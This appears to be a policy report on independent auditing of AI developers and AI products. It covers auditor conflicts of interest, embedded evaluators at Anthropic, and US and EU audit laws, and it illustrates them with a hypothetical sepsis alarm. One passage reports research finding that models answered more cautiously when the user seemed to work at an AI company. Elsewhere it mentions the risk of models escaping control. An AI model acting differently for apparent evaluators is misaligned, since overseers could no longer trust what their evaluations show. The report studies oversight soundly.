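A simple calculation shows why the changes worked together. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $1 million in future profit from a developer if its report is favourable, and nothing if it isn't. If there is a 2% chance that someone will repeat the work and expose a false report, the penalty has to exceed $50 million for the expected loss to outweigh the profit. If the chance is 25%, the penalty only has to exceed $4 million. If a central body assigns the auditors, a favourable report does not win the next contract, which removes most of the incentive to write a false one.

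How much of this applies to AI depends on what the auditor is checking and how many developers and auditors there are. A second technician can take another sample from the same pipe, and a second statistician can recount the sepsis cases that Alarm A missed. Assessing whether a general-purpose model might evade its developer's controls requires more judgement, so a different answer from a second team would not prove that the first was careless or biased. Random assignment also suits hundreds of makers of medical AI much better than a handful of leading developers and the few organisations able to assess them, because the same developer and assessor would soon be paired again.

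The trial also tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show that central payment would be enough without the repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other sectors such as finance. But they note that the US reforms after Enron let companies shop for a favourable auditor, and that Congress did not require companies to rotate audit firms, although three former heads of the financial regulator had argued for it.

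### How outsiders assess AI developers now

Non-profits, consultancies and government institutes assess advanced AI models, mostly on terms they negotiate with each developer. Huo reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding this work, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked independent audits.

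Anthropic has published the most detailed arrangements. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, with about as much access as their own risk teams and a right to publish. Six days later, Anthropic announced that it would start with the consultancy Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it says pooled or government money would be better. Stanciuc adds that no organisation uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a larger scale than Accenture.

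According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October with company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions of certain sensitive information. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

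The two arrangements differ most on payment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting this standard. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it acknowledges using a significant amount of free computing credit from developers. Accenture is harder to judge. Its annual revenue is around $70 billion, so it could afford to lose Anthropic's fees, but it also has a large business helping clients use AI and would not benefit from bad news about a product it relies on. Anthropic chose both evaluators and can presumably end either arrangement.

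METR's first reports from inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, show how the terms on publication worked in practice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing that disagreement. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Readers therefore can't check whether that evidence supports METR's conclusion.

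Auditors can also depend on companies' goodwill. METR was unusually frank about this in its pilot with four developers earlier in 2026. Its need for good working relationships with companies influenced its decision to let them drop out silently and made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and it could hardly have got the access otherwise. But a hospital or regulator needs those comparisons to judge which developer is safer.

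Two critics think that placing evaluators inside a company makes this worse. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who go to Friday staff drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, which is hard to get from outside the building. One compromise is to rotate evaluators so that nobody spends years with the same colleagues.

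A model's answers may also depend on who appears to be asking. Krywko describes research by the non-profit Transluce in which models given the same task answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but evaluators who work through employee accounts should check whether they get the same answers as ordinary customers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by several of the largest developers, argues that outside assessments complement internal safety work rather than replace it. In its view, internal teams know their systems best, while outsiders bring different methods, specialist knowledge and a fresh look. It considers outside assessments most useful when a model nears a dangerous level of ability, or when tests need classified knowledge that the developer lacks. This fairly describes how outsiders can help a developer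 make its product safer, but an audit that supports accountability is also meant to show others whether the developer has done enough.

### What happens after a finding

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined whether developers act on what outsiders find. It collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. Of these, 211 were bad news about an identifiable model or developer that could indicate a safety hazard, and 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate public response in which the company credited the finding.

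Under that strict definition, a company that quietly fixed a weakness, or announced a new filter without naming the report behind it, would count as not having responded. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The figures therefore show that an outsider usually can't tell whether developers ignore outside evaluators. The researchers found some trace of 40 of the 211 findings in public policy, and only one led to binding action.

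A duty to reply would fix the first problem without giving evaluators any power over the product. The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot order anyone to follow its safety recommendations. But when it addresses one to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must answer in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. If the maker of Alarm A had the same duty, a hospital could at least read why the maker chose not to correct a fault. The Belfer Center researchers want formal procedures for access, response, correction and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and transport.

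A stronger duty can also put pressure on the auditor. In Gujarat, auditors misreported most often for the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty. If a bad finding could take a product off the market, it matters even more that the maker doesn't choose the auditor.

### Proposals for overseeing the auditors

Accreditation is the simplest proposal. An official body would check that auditors are competent and have no obvious conflicts of interest, and it could remove those that do poor work. A state register of auditors would work similarly. Either would keep out clearly unqualified auditors but wouldn't guarantee good audits, since TÜV Rheinland and the auditors in Gujarat had official approval. Accreditation works better when the accreditor repeats some of the audits without warning.

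Others want a body that inspects auditors, modeled on the PCAOB. The best argument for one is Lamoreaux's results, which suggest that auditors work more carefully when an inspector may review their files. Who runs it also matters. Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed each other, and Deloitte gave Andersen's auditing practice a clean report within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. Congress therefore limited accountants to two of the PCAOB's five seats. An AI board would have difficulty finding independent members, because most people who understand the technology have worked for a developer or hope to. It would also need protection from politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB, although the provision did not become law.

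*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent board that would write and update the methods auditors use. The paper argues that publishing more standards without such a board does harm, because auditors end up with inconsistent rules that soon go out of date. Because the board could set one definition of sepsis for every audit, it would improve comparability more than the other proposals would, but it would not make auditors more willing to report bad news.

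In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for this kind of verification. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, and that companies don't make structured claims about it that an auditor could confirm or refute. An audit needs both, so the objection is a good one for that risk. It is much weaker for a sepsis alarm, whose maker can state how many cases it catches.

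Pooled payment addresses the problem that the other proposals leave alone. Developers would pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body would assign auditors and pay them from it. The main obstacle is that nobody has the authority to collect the money and choose the auditors. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years comes to $200 million a year, enough for up to 200 audits at the second assurance level if each cost $1 million, the minimum that Brundage and colleagues estimated.

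A company could give up some control without waiting for that. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund its Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions on whether individual posts stay up. The company can decline to add more money, but it cannot take back what it has paid if it dislikes a ruling. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on experience as a member of that board to argue that AI evaluators need independence, information, money and enough clout to enforce their decisions.

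### Weak audits and too few auditors

A bad audit may be worse than none if people trust it. Suppose 80% of sepsis alarms are safe. A weak audit passes every safe alarm and 80% of the unsafe ones, so an alarm that passes has an 83% chance of being safe, only slightly higher than before the audit. A rigorous audit that passes 95% of safe alarms and 10% of unsafe ones raises the chance to 97%. If hospitals can't tell which kind of audit an alarm has had, they may trust a weakly audited alarm as much as a rigorously audited one and stop running their own tests.

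The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could do more to protect AI companies than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to change what employers do. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers in the city and found audit reports from only 18. Because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, the researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking it.

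Audits can give a product false credibility, which is a strong reason to publish each audit's scope and assurance level and to repeat a sample of audits. Going without audits would not solve the problem, because makers would still advertise their products. Hospitals trusted Epic's accuracy figures when no outsider had checked them.

The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve quickly. Most expertise in the safety of advanced AI sits inside the companies that build it, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) points out. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, since it can't audit work that none of its members understands. Hiring from developers fills the gap fastest, but these auditors have friends at their former companies and may still own shares in them. Rules on shareholdings and waiting periods can reduce these conflicts of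 interest, but they also shrink the pool of auditors. Stricter oversight shrinks it too, as it did for small accounting firms and European notified bodies.

Regulators can stretch the supply of auditors by reserving those with the scarcest skills for work that requires them. If 30 medical products contain the same general-purpose model, one thorough audit of its developer can serve all 30 makers. A statistician and a few doctors can use a hospital's records to check how many sepsis cases Alarm A misses, and none of them needs to have trained a large model.

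## What laws and agreements now require

Most rules on auditing AI are either not yet in force or not binding. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California has passed two laws about auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire external auditors. The European Union's AI Act covers far more life-critical products, but its main duties for AI in medical devices do not start until August 2028. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, so its law provides the only record of how a mandatory AI audit has worked in practice.

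The table compares these regimes on six questions that a hospital or court would ask before relying on an audit.

| Regime | Who is audited | Criteria | Access | Who sees the result | What follows from failure | Comparable across developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest AI developers | The Act's duties and the developer's own safety framework | All materials reasonably necessary | The public and state officials, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Poorly, because each developer writes its own framework |
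| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody has to be | Each verification body proposes its own methods | Left to the contract | The company that ordered the audit | The auditor can lose its status; no set penalty for the company | Not unless auditors choose the same methods |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | Under study | Under study | Under study | Under study | Under study |
| White House accord | Six companies | Each company's own controls | Not specified | A committee of the company's board | No legal penalty | No common test |
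| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The maker, by itself or by an outside body | Legal requirements, with technical standards to follow | For outside bodies: documents, data and, as a last resort, the model | The outside body and authorities | No certificate, removal from the market, or a fine | Rarely, because makers choose their own measures |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring tools that employers use | Selection rates by sex and race, with no pass mark | Whatever the employer or vendor supplies | The public, in summary | Fines for not auditing or publishing, none for a bad result | Partly: the same ratio, but different applicants |

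### Illinois audits developers against their own promises

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to hire an auditor every year. A company qualifies if it had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent duty, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

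From 2028, each of these developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act lists ten topics for the framework, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors, but the developer sets the thresholds. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.

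Suppose one developer promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a virology test, and another sets the threshold at 70%. Each then releases a model that scores 60%. Both can pass an audit, although only the first had to add safeguards. The ten topics at least let a reader compare the two frameworks and notice the difference.

The auditor has better access than most outside evaluators have had. It can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, although the developer may require it to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor may still want to please the developer in order to be hired again the next year. The Gujarat trial got more honest reports partly by removing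 that incentive.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer chooses what to redact, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those reasons allow. The state's Attorney General also gets a redacted copy, and so may have to decide whether to sue without seeing what the developer removed.

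Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act. A company that skips the audit or breaks the framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a qualifying company's revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level costs $1 million or more, so a first fine might cost no more than a thorough audit, and bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

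The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience with experts in frontier model safety. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that no such profession exists. Non-profits such as METR do similar work, but there are no settled standards for measuring many of the risks, so the first audits may mostly check whether developers followed their own procedures.

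For a hospital, the Act's greatest limitation is its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers only a single incident that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A faulty update that caused 100 hospitals to miss 1,100 more sepsis cases would not fit the definition, however many of those patients died.

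### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California's SB 813 creates an official status for "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for this status and the procedures for revoking it by 1 January 2028, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The auditors may charge the companies they assess, but only at market rates, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

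Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. This suits a field where evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain very hard to build (Center for Democracy and Technology, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, 2026), but it does little to make results comparable. The law requires the agency to align its criteria with existing auditing standards, with comparability as a stated aim. Even so, two approved auditors could use different definitions of sepsis and report scores of 0.94 and 0.85 for the same alarm.

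SB 813 does not require anyone to hire one of these auditors. A company might still hire one to prepare for a lawsuit, because a court hearing a claim of harm from an AI system must treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. If a family sued over a missed sepsis case, for example, the system's maker could present an audit in its defence, and the family would have good reason to ask what the auditor had tested.

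The second law, AB 1405, restricts who may sell AI audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may offer or conduct a covered audit without registering. SB 813 defines these as audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a hospital that only wants to test an alarm's accuracy may not need a registered auditor. Registered auditors must avoid relationships that would impair their independence, and may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

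Virginia has only ordered a study of whether such a system would work. HB 797, reproduced in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), gave a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to report on the feasibility of a framework for verification organisations. The commission had to study licensing only if it recommended the framework. The state budgeted $25,000 for the work, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That is less than a tenth of the estimated cost of one basic audit of a frontier developer.

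The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, hopes that Virginia's legislators will consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*), though the law doesn't require the commission to recommend one. The study is still more relevant to hospitals than the Illinois audits are, because it concerns preventing personal injury and property damage from AI models and applications, with no minimum number of victims.

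### The White House accord has dates but no criteria

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks the controls.
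3. An external auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

In December, the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines for the accord, which previously had none. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each will set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, so an auditor that starts on 31 December might wait a month for standards to check the company against. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

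The commitment on board oversight is even looser. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. The administration's executive order in June also took a voluntary approach, setting up a review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). A voluntary deal can take effect faster than a statute, and these companies should have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But a company could hire an auditor, limit the audit to its strongest controls and share the report only with its board without breaking any published commitment.

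### When the EU lets makers assess themselves

The EU's AI Act regulates both AI models and their uses. It classifies some uses as high-risk and requires the makers of systems for those uses to complete a conformity assessment before sale. They must show that they have managed risks, used suitable data, kept records, provided for human oversight and achieved an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Who carries out the assessment and when the requirements start to apply depend on the use.

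| Type of system | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Remote identification by face or other physical traits | The maker, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as sorting job applications or controlling road traffic | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of products such as medical devices and lifts, where product law requires an outside check | The outside body that already checks the product | 2 August 2028 |
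| Machinery | Set by machinery law | When the Commission adds AI rules to that law |
| Aircraft and cars | Set by each sector's law | When that sector adopts its own AI rules |

A maker that assesses itself reviews its own quality system and technical documents, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on its product. This is not an audit, because nobody else checks the claims, though authorities can inspect the maker later. Self-assessment is allowed even for some systems that can kill. For example, the European Commission's *AI Act* lists safety components in transport infrastructure as high-risk because their failure could endanger lives, but the maker of software that controls traffic signals may assess itself. The Act's preamble explains that certifiers had little experience with such systems, so outside assessment should start on a small scale.

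Medical devices get an outside check because existing law already requires one for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. If the maker of Alarm A sold it in Europe, the notified body that reviews it as a medical device would also check it against the AI Act, so the maker would not need two certificates. The notified body could examine the training and test data, and could demand the trained model if other ways of checking had failed. A substantial change would require a new assessment unless the maker had described it in advance, much as the FDA's change control plans allow.

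Passing the assessment would reveal little about which alarm is better. The maker must state the product's accuracy in its instructions and name the measure it used, but the Act does not set one measure for all sepsis alarms. Technical standards are meant to define words such as "appropriate" in terms an assessor can check, and authorities presume that a maker who follows a recognised standard complies with the requirements it covers. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in autumn 2025 they were aiming for the end of 2026. Even when finished, general AI standards are unlikely to settle how sepsis is defined.

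The delay was the main reason a 2026 amendment postponed the rules, from August 2026 to December 2027 for most listed uses and from August 2027 to August 2028 for products. Makers fairly complained that they could not prepare for an assessment whose details did not exist. In the meantime, medical devices remain subject to their own law, including unannounced visits. But a system already on the market when the AI rules take effect will be exempt from them until its maker significantly changes the design. An outdated product, as Epic's original alarm became, could therefore stay in use without ever undergoing the new assessment.

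The amendment also changed how the Act works with product law. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the Commission can limit the Act's application where the law on medical devices, toys or lifts already has similar AI requirements. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission can write equivalent safety rules under the machinery regulation instead. That regulation, due to apply from January 2027, already requires an outside body to check safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning. These changes spare manufacturers duplicate paperwork, but they also make AI in different products harder to compare, because a surgical device and a factory robot may face different rules for much the same technology.

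Authorities can fine a maker that breaks the rules for high-risk systems up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw the product. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine is many times the first fine in Illinois.

### What New York City learned from auditing hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring, which is not a life-critical use of AI, but it shows what can go wrong when a law requires AI audits. An employer that uses software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before its use, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

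The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employers must publish the ratio, but the law sets no minimum. The ratio depends on who applied as well as on the tool, so it is not a reliable way to compare tools, even with a common formula. An employer whose female applicants are better qualified will get a higher ratio for women from the same software.

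Wright and colleagues found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among the 391 employers they checked. So few published anything probably mainly because the law's scope is narrow. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor, and the employer decides whether that is true. An employer can say that its recruiters weigh the score equally with a CV, and outsiders can't easily show otherwise.

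Employers also had little to gain from publishing. A poor ratio could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, while the fine for a violation is at most $500 the first time and $1,500 after that. Fines can accumulate daily, but only if the city finds the violation.

Later reviews suggest the city was not checking compliance closely enough. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Candidates who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. In a 2024 interview study, Groves and colleagues found that auditors struggled to get data from employers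 and software vendors, and that people disagreed about who counted as an independent auditor.

Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems. Revenue and computing power are easier to establish than how much a recruiter relies on a score, and the state will publish a list of the large frontier developers that register from 2027. In 2028, anyone will be able to compare that list with the audit reports and see which reports are missing. A developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, whereas New York's audit law does not allow fines for an employer's ratio, however poor. Illinois has not settled whether officials will check the reports themselves or wait for complaints.

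### Who checks the model inside the product

Suppose a hospital buys Alarm A in late 2028, and the alarm runs on a general-purpose model from a large American developer. An auditor in Illinois has checked whether the developer followed its framework for the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the FDA regulates the alarm, it has reviewed the finished product. Neither had to check whether the developer's latest update makes the model worse at recognising sepsis. That check is left to the product maker, which failed to do it in the earlier example of a missed case.

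The division is partly sensible, because a developer cannot test its model for every use, and a good test of the whole alarm will catch many of the model's faults without a separate examination. But product testing is a poor way to check claims about the developer's conduct, such as which data it used for training. The maker of Alarm A also may not learn of a fault affecting other customers unless the developer discloses it.

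Even the Illinois audit requirement does not cover smaller models. Mixtral 8x7B, used in the San Diego sepsis system, is the only general-purpose model this report found to have worked in a live sepsis alarm. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one), and Mixtral uses about 13 billion parameters at a time. It would have needed about 1.3 quadrillion training tokens to reach the Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, far more text than developers use. The Act therefore would not cover Mixtral, whatever its developer's revenue.

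The EU comes closest to covering both sides. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to tell product makers about the models' abilities and limits. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the Commission's AI Office can demand access to those models and test them itself. The Act's definition of those risks includes serious effects on public health, so it could in principle cover a fault that spreads to many hospitals. However, the industry code that supports these duties concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation.

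Even in the EU, nobody has to combine the two inspections. A notified body may ask the maker of Alarm A for training data that only the model's developer holds, and the AI Office has no routine duty to tell the notified body what it has learned about the model. According to EUbusiness, the 2026 amendment clarified when the AI Office supervises a system as well as the model inside it, but this applies only if the same company developed both. It therefore does not cover Alarm A, whose maker bought the model from another company.

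The gap is smaller in aviation for now because EASA plans to keep machine learning out of the most critical components. It is larger for cars because American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, so no regulator approves a new car's software before sale, including any general-purpose model inside it. For hospitals, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* lists a bill, AB 2575, on how health-care providers use AI that helps with diagnosis and treatment. Such rules can make a hospital check its own practice but cannot give it access to the developer's records.

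A contract could provide that access before the law does. The product maker could insist that the developer's auditor also confirm a few facts that matter for medical use, such as which version the developer serves to customers, how it announces changes and whether known test records were in the training data. The auditor in Illinois will already be examining the developer's records, so this would add little work, and every product maker that uses the model could rely on the same answers.
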